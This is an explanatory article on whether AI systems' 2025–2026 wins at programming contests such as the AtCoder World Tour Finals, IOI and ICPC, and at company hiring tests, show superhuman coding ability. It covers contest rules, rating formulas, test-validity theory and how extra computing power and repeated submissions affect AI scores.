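# Programming contest wins and company engineering tests as evidence of superhuman coding ability in AI

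## The tests, the claim and what validity means

Competitive programming is a sport in which people write short programs under a time limit to solve set problems, and a computer marks the results. Employers use related tests to choose software engineers. By 2026 AI systems had beaten the best contestants in the world. An OpenAI system won both divisions of that year's AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, one of the sport's most prestigious events, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Anthropic's models had also outscored applicants on the company's own hiring test. Both companies still went on employing engineers, which is puzzling if the results mean that AI codes better than anyone alive. The results may mean something narrower, or engineers may be paid largely for work other than writing code. A company may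 also want people to direct and check a system that codes better than they do, so the fact that these companies still employ engineers does not show that people code better than AI.

### How the contests work

Most contests run on an online judge, a server that compiles each submitted program and runs it on test inputs the contestant cannot see. The judge returns a verdict during the contest. *FAIR* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI is changing competitive programming, lists the usual verdicts as Accepted, Wrong Answer, and Time Limit Exceeded, which means the program ran too long. A contestant whose program fails can fix it and submit again.

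The following problem is far easier than any at a world final, but it shows what a contestant is given. A shop has a list of its daily costs for n days, all positive whole numbers, and a budget B. The contestant must write a program that prints the largest number of consecutive days whose total cost is at most B. The problem statement allows up to 200,000 days, daily costs of up to one billion, and two seconds of running time. It also gives a sample with costs 4, 2, 5, 1, 3, 6 and a budget of 10. The answer is 3, because days two to four cost 8 and every run of four days costs more than 10.

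The obvious program checks every pair of first and last days. For 200,000 days that makes about 20 billion stretches of days, too many to check in two seconds. A faster program keeps a window of days. It moves the right edge forward one day at a time, adding the new cost, and whenever the total exceeds B it drops days from the left until the rest fit again. Each day enters the window once and leaves it at most once, so about 400,000 steps are enough. With a large budget the total can reach 200 trillion, but an ordinary 32-bit integer holds only about two billion, so a contestant who has the right idea but stores the total in that type still gets Wrong Answer on the big hidden tests. The contestant never has to find out what the shop really wants or keep the program working next year.

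The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for secondary-school students, who compete alone. Under the 2026 rules, they had five hours to solve three tasks on each of two days. Each task is worth up to 100 points, which the organisers divide among subtasks with different input limits (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026, *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*). In the shop problem, the slow program would earn the points for a subtask with at most 1,000 days, because it would have only about 500,000 runs to check. At IOI 2025, contestants could submit up to 50 times per task, with no penalty for wrong submissions. Roughly the top twelfth of contestants receive gold, the next sixth silver and the next quarter bronze. A "gold-medal" result therefore places an AI system in about the top 8%, which is a much lower standard than beating the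 winner.

At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. The 2025 World Finals had 12 problems, and a program earned credit only if it passed every hidden test. Teams rank by the number of problems they solve, and penalty time breaks ties. Penalty time is the sum of the times taken to solve each problem, measured from the start of the contest, plus 20 minutes for each wrong attempt on a solved problem. In an example from Kattis' *ICPC North America Championship 2021*, a contestant solves problem A at 30 minutes after two wrong attempts, solves problem C at 45 minutes after one, and fails three times on problem B without solving it. The total is 30 + 45 + 60 = 135 minutes, and the failures on B do not count. Teams reach the finals through regional contests. ICPC admits only one team per institution and bars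 anyone who has already competed in two World Finals, so its champions are the best of a young and fairly inexperienced field.

Codeforces, the largest online contest platform, is open to anyone. Its regular rounds give contestants about two hours to solve about five problems, with scoring similar to the ICPC's. People take part from home, whereas the organisers of the IOI and the ICPC search contestants at the door and block their internet access.

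AtCoder, a Japanese platform, brings its strongest users to Tokyo each year for finals in two divisions. It invites twelve people to each, with no upper age limit. They qualify on points from the previous year's contests, with 100 for first place, 75 for second, and so on down to 1 for thirtieth. The Algorithm division is a timed contest with exactly specified problems, in which hidden tests check whether a program is correct and fast enough. The *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* had five problems worth between 900 and 2,500 points, and the finalists had seven hours. Ties went to whoever reached the score sooner, with five minutes added for each incorrect attempt.

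A contest in the Heuristic division instead sets an optimisation problem whose best answer nobody can provably find in the time, and ranks contestants by how good their solutions are. A typical problem would be to route a fleet of delivery vans, each with limited room, past a thousand addresses over the shortest total distance. Contestants look for good methods and keep improving them. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* gives factory planning and power-grid balancing as examples of similar problems in industry. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* consisted of a single problem over two days, whereas the 2025 final lasted ten hours. Finalists could resubmit without penalty but had to wait five minutes each time. The on-screen ranking was provisional. For the final ranking, AtCoder ran each person's last working submission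 on fresh inputs, so that nobody could win by tuning a program to the inputs behind the provisional scores.

### Ratings

Contest sites also keep a running estimate of each user's strength. Codeforces uses a variant of the system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Its core is a formula that turns the gap between two ratings into an expected result:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

Ra and Rb are the ratings of contestants A and B, and E is A's chance of finishing ahead, with a tie counting as half. Equal ratings give E = 0.5. If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so A should finish ahead ten times for every time B does. A lead of 800 points gives about 0.99.

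After a contest, the site compares results with expectations. In the simplest version, a player's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, E is the player's expected chance of winning, and K sets how fast ratings move. With K at 32, the favourite in the 400-point example would gain about 3 points by winning, and the underdog would gain about 29. A Codeforces round has thousands of entrants, and the formula for the chance of winning applies to every pair of them. A's expected place is one plus the sum of the chances that each other entrant finishes ahead of A.

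The Codeforces tiers that Pan and colleagues list run from Newbie, up to 1199, to Legendary Grandmaster, from 3000. These ratings only compare people who compete in the same pool and kind of contest, so they don't measure other kinds of work. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in the next round, not ten times the skill. AI developers still quote the ratings when they announce a model, so often that Pan and colleagues call the Codeforces rating the de facto gold standard for measuring models' ability to write code.

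### Hiring tests

Employers test programmers in several ways. Some set short timed puzzles, much like easy contest problems, to narrow a large pool of applicants, and others watch a candidate write code in an interview. A take-home test is a practical exercise that applicants do in their own time under a set limit. The applicant typically builds or improves a small piece of software like those the job involves, and an engineer reads the result or a program measures it, for example by its running speed. Technology companies also recruit contest medallists and have run their own contests, such as Google Code Jam. AtCoder (2025) offers recruitment services and a guide for employers on how its ratings relate to performance at work. The idea that a contest score reveals something about a working programmer therefore predates any AI result, and employers have acted on it.

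### What "superhuman coding" can mean

In its weakest sense, "superhuman coding" means doing better than the best person at one type of task. Compilers have long met this definition, because they translate source code into machine instructions faster and more reliably than anyone could by hand, but people don't consider them great programmers. In a much stronger sense, the term means doing better than the best people across a professional's whole range of tasks, including changing large programs that someone else wrote and working out what a customer needs.

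A third sense comes from AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario of how AI progress might unfold. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the part of the scenario's research that deals with dates, defines "superhuman coder" as a technical term. An AI company has one when it could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent on average finishing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed here means how soon the task is done, not how fast the agent types or "thinks". The agents must be able to do coding tasks in any of the human researchers' specialities. For a company with 100 research engineers, the definition requires 3,000 agents, which together would work as fast as 90,000 copies of its best engineer.

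The definition is narrower than superiority across the profession because it covers only coding for AI research and leaves people to think up the experiments and decide which matter most. It is also harder to meet in one respect, since a system could write better code than every professional and still fall short by costing too much to run. The essay *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* objects that coding is hard to separate from prioritising, because even on a task as specific as speeding up one piece of code, somebody must choose which approach to try first, divide the work among the agents and combine the results.

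Lifland and Jurkovic did not expect a test result to be enough for their milestone. One of their two forecasting methods starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research engineering tasks, and then adds time for the abilities AI would still lack. These include working on programs of more than 500,000 lines and working from a vague description without ready-made automatic checks. For the second alone, Lifland's median was 6 months of progress at the 2024 pace and Jurkovic's was 3, while two professional forecasters together came to about 18. The spread shows how uncertain the gap between test and job was. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding some three to five years later than the earlier model had. Both forecasts predate the contest wins of 2026.

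### Three claims about a win

People draw conclusions of very different strength from the same contest or hiring test result. The broad claim is that a win shows AI is better than the best humans at programming work in general. The narrow claim is that a win shows only that AI is better at that kind of test under its rules. The indicator claim falls between these two and is that a win makes it more likely that AI is, or soon will be, superior in general, but does not establish it.

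How much more likely a win makes general superiority depends on the chance that an AI system would win without being better in general, which people seldom state. Suppose someone gives general superiority a prior probability of 10% and is sure that a generally superior system would win. If a system without that superiority had an even chance of winning, the win should raise the 10% to only about 18%. If it had a one-in-ten chance, the win should raise it to about 53%. These figures are made up, but the strength of a win as evidence of general superiority depends on which of the two chances is closer to the truth. The words "or soon" add a forecast, which also needs evidence about trends.

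### Validity

Psychologists who design examinations and aptitude tests have long argued about the validity of inferences of this kind. The profession's joint standards, quoted in *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016), define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. On this view, validity is a property of the interpretation. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) makes the same point: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." An IOI score may be excellent evidence for predicting next year's IOI results but poor evidence for deciding who should run a bank's payment system. We therefore can't say whether the IOI is "a valid test of coding" until somebody specifies what they want to conclude from it.

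The construct is the ability that a test is meant to measure. For the broad claim, it is something like general programming ability. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute that the tester assumes people have and show in their performance. In his 1995 paper *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick also allowed for scores that describe groups, objects and institutions, so the theory extends fairly easily to software. But he held that whether a score keeps its meaning from one population to another is always an empirical question. Testers use the term measurement invariance when a score means the same thing in two populations, here people and AI models. A stricter school of thought calls a test valid only if differences in the ability cause the differences in score. On that view, it would matter a great deal whether a model's contest score comes from the same sort of ability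 as a person's.

Messick names two ways an interpretation can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation is a test's failure to cover important parts of the ability. An algorithm contest never includes work on a ten-year-old program written by other people, so it underrepresents programming in general, though not algorithm design. Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the ability in question. Such factors can lower a score, as when a strong programmer tires in the seventh hour, or raise it, as when a contestant has already seen nearly the same problem. In Messick's view every assessment has both flaws to some extent, so a flaw justifies dismissing a result only if it is large enough to change the conclusion.

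Sometimes a tester can set the construct aside and check whether scores predict a later outcome, such as job performance, which is called predictive validity. Cronbach and Meehl imagine an employer who tests applicants with toy blocks. The employer has no interest in blocks, but the score may predict something that does matter. With a work sample, the behaviour in the test may itself be what the employer wants. A take-home test is close to a work sample, while an algorithm contest is, for most jobs, closer to the block test. Cronbach and Meehl also warn that the outcome can be as poor a measure as the test. In programming, the outcome on record may be little more than a manager's opinion.

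Michael Kane, a later measurement theorist, made the approach easier to apply by advising that the intended interpretation be written out as a chain of inferences, with evidence sought for each one. For a claim about contests, the chain runs from what a system did, to its score, to how it would do on similar tasks, to how it would do in real programming work.

Scoring, the step from performance to score, depends on correct hidden tests and on rules that treat the competitors alike. At IOI 2026, for example, the system that Ficek and colleagues built scored 535.4 and the top contestant scored 498.27, but the IOI did not supervise the system's run. This step covers the record of AI results against top contestants and the arguments about fairness, which concern how much computing power the AI side used, how many attempts it made, and whether its score is comparable to a person's.

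The next inference is generalisation, from the score to expected performance on similar tasks. Five problems on one day are a small sample, and a different five might have suited another contestant better. Wins in several contests with different problem setters strengthen this inference. The narrow claim depends only on scoring and generalisation.

The broad claim also needs extrapolation, the step from contest-like tasks to the real domain. Evidence on whether contest skill carries over to software engineering bears directly on this step. Company engineering tests and benchmarks built from real projects are closer to the job and so need less extrapolation, though they may still leave out maintenance over months and years, unclear requirements and work with other people. Measurement invariance matters most in this step. An employer who hires a contest medallist relies on experience of how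 abilities go together in people, which may be a poor guide to AI. The indicator claim can hold even if extrapolation is weak, provided that contest performance has some connection with the rest of the work.

Cronbach and Meehl argue that successful predictions about very different behaviours support an interpretation more than the same number of predictions about similar ones. A fourth or fifth win in an algorithm contest mostly strengthens the case for generalisation, which may already be strong by then. Success at something quite unlike a contest, such as a year of good changes to a large working program, would give the broad claim more support.

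Kane's scheme has another step, from an interpretation to a decision. Even an AI company that accepted the broad claim would have to consider what the system costs to run and who would be responsible for its mistakes before deciding to stop hiring engineers.

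## How AI systems have done against top contestants

One person finished ahead of OpenAI's system at an AtCoder final in July 2025, but a year later OpenAI beat every finalist in both divisions. The table lists the main events of that period, starting with the 2025 final.

| Event | Human field | Time | AI result | Best human result | Status of the AI entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2025, Heuristic | 12 people | 10 hours | OpenAI, second | First, by about 9.5% | Exhibition |
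| IOI 2025 | 330 people | Two days of 5 hours | OpenAI, sixth | Five people ahead of it | Separate AI track |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | 139 teams of three | 5 hours | OpenAI 12 of 12 problems, Google 10 | 11 problems | Outside the official ranking |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 | 804 people | 4 hours | Sakana AI, first | Second | Ordinary standings |
| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, Heuristic | 12 people | Two days | OpenAI, first | Far behind | Exhibition |
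| AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026, Algorithm | 12 people | 7 hours | OpenAI, 8,300 points | 4,300 points | Exhibition |
| IOI 2026 | Nearly 400 people | Two days of 5 hours | Ficek and colleagues, 535.4 points | 498.27 points | Developer's own run |

### Before the finals

DeepMind's AlphaCode (2022) was the first system to do about as well as an ordinary contestant. For each problem it generated up to a million programs, threw out those that failed the sample tests in the problem statement, grouped the rest by behaviour and submitted at most ten. DeepMind tested it on ten past Codeforces contests with more than 5,000 entrants each. On average it would have finished slightly below the middle of the field.

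OpenAI's later systems are reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) reported that one of them, o1-ioi, scored 213 out of 600 points at IOI 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026), that was the 49th percentile and narrowly short of a bronze medal. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, the score rose to 362, just above the threshold for gold. So the system had often written a better program than the ones it submitted under the 50-submission limit.

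Its successor, o3, later scored 396 on the same problems with 50 submissions and without the selection rules that OpenAI's engineers wrote by hand for o1-ioi. OpenAI estimated o3's Codeforces rating at 2724, which is higher than nearly all users' ratings but below the 3000 required for the top tier. o3 also did better than earlier models on software engineering tasks.

### The 2025 contests

In the heuristic final of July 2025, contestants had to bring each robot on a grid to its own destination with as few commands as possible. A command could move a single robot or a whole group, and contestants could add walls and assign robots to groups before the first move. Walls help because a robot that runs into one stays put while the rest of its group moves on, so the same commands can take different robots to different places.

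Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer who competes as Psyho, thought that an elaborate design covering groups, routes and walls all at once would take too long to write. As 홍 (2026) recounts in *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*, he put the robots into one group, sent them along a set route, and kept changing the walls to improve the result. Robots that had not arrived by the end moved individually. Psyho said afterwards that he prefers simple methods because he can test and correct them quickly, and loses less time if the idea is wrong.

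Psyho scored 1,812,272,558,909 points to the OpenAI model's 1,654,675,725,406, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). This 9.5% margin, shown in the table, doesn't measure how much better a programmer Psyho was, because the scoring formula is specific to this problem. The other eleven finalists scored below the model. It ran for ten hours without human help and led for much of the contest. Psyho overtook it only near the end. OpenAI sponsored the event but did not reveal which model it had used, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*.

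At IOI 2025, OpenAI's system ranked sixth against the 330 human contestants. It placed in the 98th percentile, up from o1-ioi's 49th a year earlier. Its score was high enough for a gold medal, though five secondary-school students scored higher.

The ICPC World Finals followed on 4 September in Baku. UBC Computer Science's *UBC Competitive Programming team places 1st in Canada in ICPC World Finals* (2025) reports that 139 teams competed. St. Petersburg State University won with 11 of the 12 problems. The final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025) shows that the team solved problem G on its third attempt, in minute 298 of 300. The University of Tokyo and Beijing Jiaotong University came next with ten problems each. None of these three teams solved problem C.

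OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems. GPT-5, which was already publicly available, solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission. With only GPT-5's 11, OpenAI would have tied with St. Petersburg, and penalty time would have decided the ranking. St. Petersburg's penalty was 1,478 minutes, including 200 for wrong attempts. The twelfth problem put OpenAI ahead regardless of its penalty. OpenAI clearly won under the rules, but by only one problem, against a team of three students sharing a computer.

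Google's entry, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, solved ten problems. It competed remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the human teams, according to a Google post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). An OpenAI researcher confirmed to Willison that OpenAI's system could run the code it wrote but had no internet access.

Sakana AI's ALE-Agent was the first AI system to win a heuristic contest outright. Sakana AI reported that the agent placed 21st among about 1,000 people in a live AtCoder contest in May 2025. That December, it came first in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, ahead of 804 people. The agent relied on several leading models and a lot of test-time compute, which is computing power used while a model works on a problem. Sakana AI put the cost at $1,300. Anyone may enter these regular contests, so the field was far larger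 than at a World Tour final but also much less selective. Winning is still hard, because a few very strong entrants are enough to keep an AI out of first place.

### AtCoder World Tour Finals 2026

OpenAI was again a sponsor in 2026, and it entered both divisions. A year earlier, its models had not been good enough for the Algorithm division, according to Understanding AI. AtCoder billed the match as an exhibition and offered an extra 600,000 yen, the Humanity Prevails Award, to anyone who came first and beat the AI.

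The heuristic final came first. AtCoder accepted no submissions between 10 p.m. on the first day and 8 a.m. the next morning. The organisers had chosen a problem intended to favour people, but OpenAI's system "completely demolished human competitors", Psyho told Understanding AI. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to reach its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict. If Psyho is right, the system's lead was at least partly due to speed, and skilled people might have matched its score if they had a week.

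The Algorithm final took place the next day. Its finalists included tourist, a Belarusian with an AtCoder rating of 3797 who was first in the qualifying table (AtCoder, *Algorithm Finalists*, 2026).

OpenAI's system solved problems A, B and C quickly and then got stuck. After two hours it had made several failed attempts at D and E, while no human had yet solved more than one problem. It solved D after about three hours and E later still. The Decoder took this timeline from Psyho, who followed the match on X. Psyho concluded from the long wait that AI had moved past the stage at which it either found a correct solution quickly or was completely helpless. Earlier wins had not shown whether these systems could make progress on a problem that resisted the first few attempts, but this system could when it had hours and enough computing power.

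The system scored 8,300 points, the maximum, and the runner-up, whom The Decoder names as tour1st, scored 4,300. Because the system got the maximum score, the contest doesn't show the upper limit of its ability on such problems. Nearly double the score also doesn't mean double the ability, because the whole 4,000-point difference comes from two problems, C (1,500 points) and E (2,500 points), that none of the twelve finalists solved.

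No human finalist solved C or E, while the AI took longest on D and E. Psyho and Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, both considered D and E unusually hard even for AtCoder. Yet tour1st must have solved D to score 4,300 points. Problems A and B were worth 900 points each, and D and E 2,500 each, so the only way to reach that total is to solve A, B and either D or E, and only the AI solved E. A person therefore solved D, which took the AI three hours, but no person solved C, which the AI solved in roughly an hour or less. People and AI may find different things difficult, or the finalists may have chosen to skip C because they had limited time and D was worth more points, but five problems are too few to tell.

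During the livestream, Minaiev said the system combined a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a small harness, the software that runs the model's code, manages repeated attempts and chooses what to submit. The harness let the system use more computing power during the contest. The system had no internet access. The Decoder does not report how much computing power the system used or how many attempts ran in parallel, so outsiders cannot work out what the win cost. Minaiev also said that the system had typically solved every problem in under an hour in tests on earlier contests, and that OpenAI could not have solved most of the final's problems six months earlier.

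At the award ceremony the organisers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards, one for each division.

In August 2026, Ficek and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA ran their AI system on that year's IOI tasks, and it also outscored the top contestant, Xu Qiwen of China. Xu had beaten nearly 400 other contestants, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). The ICPC scheduled its 2026 World Finals for November.

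### What the scores establish

OpenAI's system solved five very hard algorithm problems in seven hours, while the best of twelve elite contestants solved three. Contest programs either pass or fail hidden tests, so the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the code.

Luck is a poor explanation for the two AtCoder wins. If the system had been exactly as good as each of the twelve finalists in each division, it would have had a 1 in 13 chance of winning each final and, assuming the results were independent, about a 1 in 169 chance of winning both. The size of the margins makes luck even less likely. The wins also came in two quite different kinds of contest. Together with the ICPC result and Sakana AI's win, they strongly support the narrow claim that AI is better at such tests under their rules. The evidence for heuristic contests is thinner than for algorithm contests, since it consists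 mainly of one final and one open contest, and it includes a defeat in the summer of 2025.

The contests establish that AI produces more than top contestants within the time allowed. That is a weaker result than finding solutions beyond human reach, because finalists who can't solve a problem in seven hours might solve it in seventy. Still, producing more in the time allowed may be all that matters to someone who needs a hard algorithm by this evening.

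The results also give some evidence of the rate of change, which the indicator claim needs. At the IOI, OpenAI went from the middle of the field to sixth place in one year. In AtCoder's Algorithm division, it went from not being good enough to compete to a perfect score in about the same time. Larger computing budgets and better harnesses may explain part of the gain, and the published figures are not enough to separate their effects from those of better models. Minaiev's remark about the previous six months suggests that the models improved a great deal, though Minaiev works for OpenAI and was describing its own system.

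### How people interpreted the wins

OpenAI has presented its results as evidence of general ability. It stressed that it had not trained its systems specifically for each competition, and described its ICPC entry as an ensemble of general-purpose reasoning models. Ficek and colleagues, by contrast, trained their IOI models on 22,000 selected contest problems. If OpenAI's description is accurate, its wins are somewhat stronger evidence of general ability than a specialised system's would be, since a program built only for contests could be useless for other work. But a system that wasn't trained for a particular competition may still have trained on many competition problems, and a general-purpose model can be much stronger in some areas than in others. How far contest ability extends to other work has to be measured separately.

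After its win, Sakana AI wrote that AI agents could now match or exceed top human experts in complex tasks requiring extended reasoning. One contest with 804 entrants supports that claim for optimisation problems that are scored automatically, but it offers little evidence about other complex tasks, including most of what senior engineers do.

Psyho has been more careful. After the 2025 final he said that humanity had prevailed "for now", and in his later analysis he warned against drawing firm conclusions from a single contest, even one he had won. He said one of the AI's strengths was that it could try many changes at once. He has also pointed out that AtCoder's on-site algorithm problems take a lot of thought and relatively little implementation. A win there is therefore better evidence that an AI can find the key idea than that it can write and organise a lot of code, though people who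 hear that AI has won a "coding competition" may well assume the reverse.

Understanding AI said that 2026 was probably the last time people had a realistic chance of winning a programming competition against the top AI models. Its subheading said that human programmers "aren't obsolete — at least not yet", and it did not make the broader claim that AI has superhuman coding ability. The forecast about contests looks sound even against the strongest objection, that organisers could look for problems that suit people, because AtCoder's organisers had just tried that in the heuristic final and the AI won easily.

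In an interview with the Polish news agency PAP, which 홍 summarises, Psyho said he thought people would still contribute certain abilities, including judging which approach is promising and developing an untested idea to the end. The 2026 finals are evidence against this, since OpenAI's system kept working on problems D and E for hours after its first attempts failed, and solved both. Psyho also expected that people would still define what to build and what it should do, even if AI came to write all the code. The contests can't test that prediction, because the organisers decide what the program must do before anyone starts.

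## Whether the comparison with human contestants is fair

The Decoder reported that OpenAI's system at IOI 2025 had the same five-hour limit and cap of 50 submissions per task as the students. When AI developers say that a system competed under the same conditions as people, they usually mean that it had the same problems, time limit and submission limit, and no internet access. These limits matter because they stop a system from looking up a published solution or spending a week on a problem. Both sides' programs are also graded on the same hidden tests.

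The organisers wrote the contest rules for people and had no reason to forbid things that people can't do. A student types one program at a time and is tired by the fifth hour, while an AI system can write hundreds in parallel, produces each one faster than anyone can type, and does not tire. The rules also don't limit how much computing power the system can use.

How much AI's faster typing and freedom from fatigue matter depends on what someone wants to conclude from the comparison. If the aim is to measure skill at designing algorithms, typing speed and fatigue aren't part of that skill, and they make people look worse than they are. For someone who just needs a working program soon, AI's speed and stamina are real advantages. Typing speed, at least, is probably a minor factor in contests like AtCoder's, where solutions are short, and making many attempts in parallel can change a score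 far more.

### What extra attempts are worth

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a certain problem on any one attempt, and its attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one of them is correct, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of writing a correct program on each attempt, ten attempts give it about a 40% chance of at least one correct program, and fifty give it about 92% (1 − 0.95^50). A student with the same 5% chance would not have time for fifty attempts at each of three tasks in five hours, because that would mean finishing a program every two minutes.

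The formula holds for a single problem, but it overstates the benefit of repeated attempts when applied to an average success rate over many problems. Suppose a model succeeds every time on one problem in twenty and never on the others. Its average is also 5%, but with 50 attempts at each problem it would still solve only 5% of them.

Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any of the programs is right, even if no one knows which one. A system that had to submit one of its 50 programs at random would still succeed only 5% of the time. In a contest, the system can find out which one is right by submitting one program after another until one passes. Wrong submissions carry no penalty at the IOI and matter only for ties at the ICPC, where OpenAI's system needed nine submissions for its twelfth problem in 2025.

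A system that writes more programs than it may submit has to choose among them without the judge's help. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, measured how much this choice matters. They had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, write 5,000 programs for each subtask of IOI 2025, then tried several ways of choosing 50 submissions per task. Random choice scored 300 points out of 600. A better method grouped programs that gave identical outputs on a set of test inputs, took one program from each group, and had the model compare these programs in pairs. Submitting from the groups with the most wins scored 447, just above the gold threshold of 438.

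The same method scored 332 when it had only 50 programs per subtask to choose from, so choosing from 5,000 added about 115 points. This gain depended on a good selection method, because 50 programs drawn at random from 5,000 are no better on average than the first 50.

Mathematics contests give entrants no feedback from a judge, so at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the system in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) had to select the proofs good enough to submit. Two automatic checkers put its total at about 32 points out of 42, but the official graders gave it 30. The error was small, but it was about twice the system's one-point margin over the gold threshold of 29.

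### NVIDIA's system at IOI 2026

NVIDIA is one of the few AI developers to have explained how its winning system works, so its run on the IOI 2026 tasks is the best case for seeing what the extra resources did. Ficek and colleagues had their system work on each task in five rounds of ten submissions, which used all 50 allowed.

In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote 200 programs in parallel and the system discarded those that would not compile. To avoid submitting ten versions of the same idea, the system then picked ten dissimilar programs. It started with the one that looked most complete by a simple rule, then repeatedly added the one whose text was least similar to those already picked. It grouped every other program with the pick it most resembled and submitted the best-looking program from each group to the judge.

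The judge returned a score for each subtask. In the next round, the model received the best scores so far and a few of the earlier programs, and had to choose an unsolved subtask and write a better program for it. Later attempts were therefore not independent, and pass@k understates what they could achieve. A student who resubmits after a partial score does much the same, but with one program at a time.

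For the last round, the team raised the number of programs to 1,000. The model wrote code to produce 100 test inputs, the system ran every program on them, and a scoring script, also written by the model, ranked the results. The ten highest-ranked programs used up the remaining submissions. The five rounds produced up to 1,800 programs per task, or 10,800 for the whole olympiad. The system used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 data-centre chips at once.

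The team accepted a less accurate model in order to generate more attempts. Storing the model's numbers less precisely cut its score for a single attempt on the IOI 2025 tasks from 59.4% to 52.8%, but each chip then produced text 3.7 times as fast. This would have been a bad choice for someone who had to rely on one answer, but it made sense here because the system could check and refine so many.

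The system scored 535.4 points, and the top contestant scored 498.27. The IOI did not supervise the run, so the evidence that the system kept to the limits is NVIDIA's own account. The team plans to release the model and code, which others could use to repeat the run. Ficek and colleagues caution that the system and the contestants had the same time and submission limits but not the same resources.

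After the olympiad, NVIDIA ran a more general version of its system, without the enlarged last round, five times on the same tasks. It averaged 521.7 points, but the scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one run scored slightly below the top student. The gap between the best and worst runs was larger than the 37-point margin of the live win. The system would probably beat the top contestant again on those tasks, but not every time.

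The results on the IOI 2025 tasks show how much of the score came from the extra attempts and feedback. The table gives the scores of two NVIDIA models out of 600 points; gold required 438.3. Nano-CC is a small model, and Ultra-CC is the general version of the large model that the team adapted for 2026.

| Model | One program per task | Best of 200 programs, no submission limit | Full system, 50 submissions |
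|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-CC | 291 | 461 | 468 |
| Ultra-CC | 304 | 505 | 502 |

With one program per task, both models score well below gold, and the full system adds between 177 and 198 points. The two models are nearly equal on a single attempt, but the larger one scores clearly higher with many attempts. A single-attempt score can therefore be a poor guide to how well a full system will perform.

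However, a student who had to write each program once, without running it or seeing a verdict, would lose many points too, so 304 shouldn't be treated as the model's "real" score and the rest dismissed as a trick. The fairest comparison would be with an AI that works on one solution at a time, testing and correcting it as a student does, but NVIDIA's figures don't include that case.

### Ratings given to models

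Contest ratings have the same problems, but they are harder to see. Most models never enter a rated contest, so their ratings are estimates. A developer usually takes past Codeforces rounds, has the model write several programs for each problem, and works out where its score would have placed it among the people who took part. The developer then gives the model the rating at which a contestant would be expected to finish in that place.

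The score depends on wrong submissions as well as solved problems, so the developer must decide the order in which the model would have submitted its programs. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on some earlier NVIDIA models, assumes a random order. If k of N programs are correct, each wrong program is equally likely to fall in any of the k + 1 gaps before, between and after them, and it counts against the model only if it comes before the first correct one. The expected number of penalties is therefore (N − k)/(k + 1). With eight programs, one of them correct, this is 3.5 wrong submissions, a deduction of 175 points at the usual 50 points each. With three correct programs, it is 1.25 wrong submissions.

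In *When Elo Lies*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how much such choices matter, using five models and rounds from 2025. Putting the correct program first instead of last raised a model's rating by up to 394 points. The choice of contest mattered even more. One model was rated 2070 in the second-hardest division and 948 in the easiest. Repeating the test on the same eight contests changed one model's average by 349 points. In one contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its ratings for the two runs differed by 1,348 points.

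By the Elo formula, a lead of 349 points means odds of more than seven to one. A gap that would clearly separate two people can therefore be noise between two models, or even between two runs of the same model. Averaging over many contests reduces this noise, but it can't remove a bias common to every contest, such as the assumption that the model submits its programs the moment the contest starts.

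*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a benchmark of problems from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests, estimates that assuming infinite typing speed adds 200 to 300 points to a model's rating. It avoids this bias by ignoring time and using the difficulty ratings that Codeforces gives its problems. A contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own, and the Elo formula gives the chance for any other problem. A model's rating is the one that best fits which problems it solved and which it failed, with a statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards the middle. Unlike a plain success rate, this rating takes account of difficulty. One model solved 75% of problems on an easy topic and 37% on a hard one, but its ratings were 1923 and 2495 respectively.

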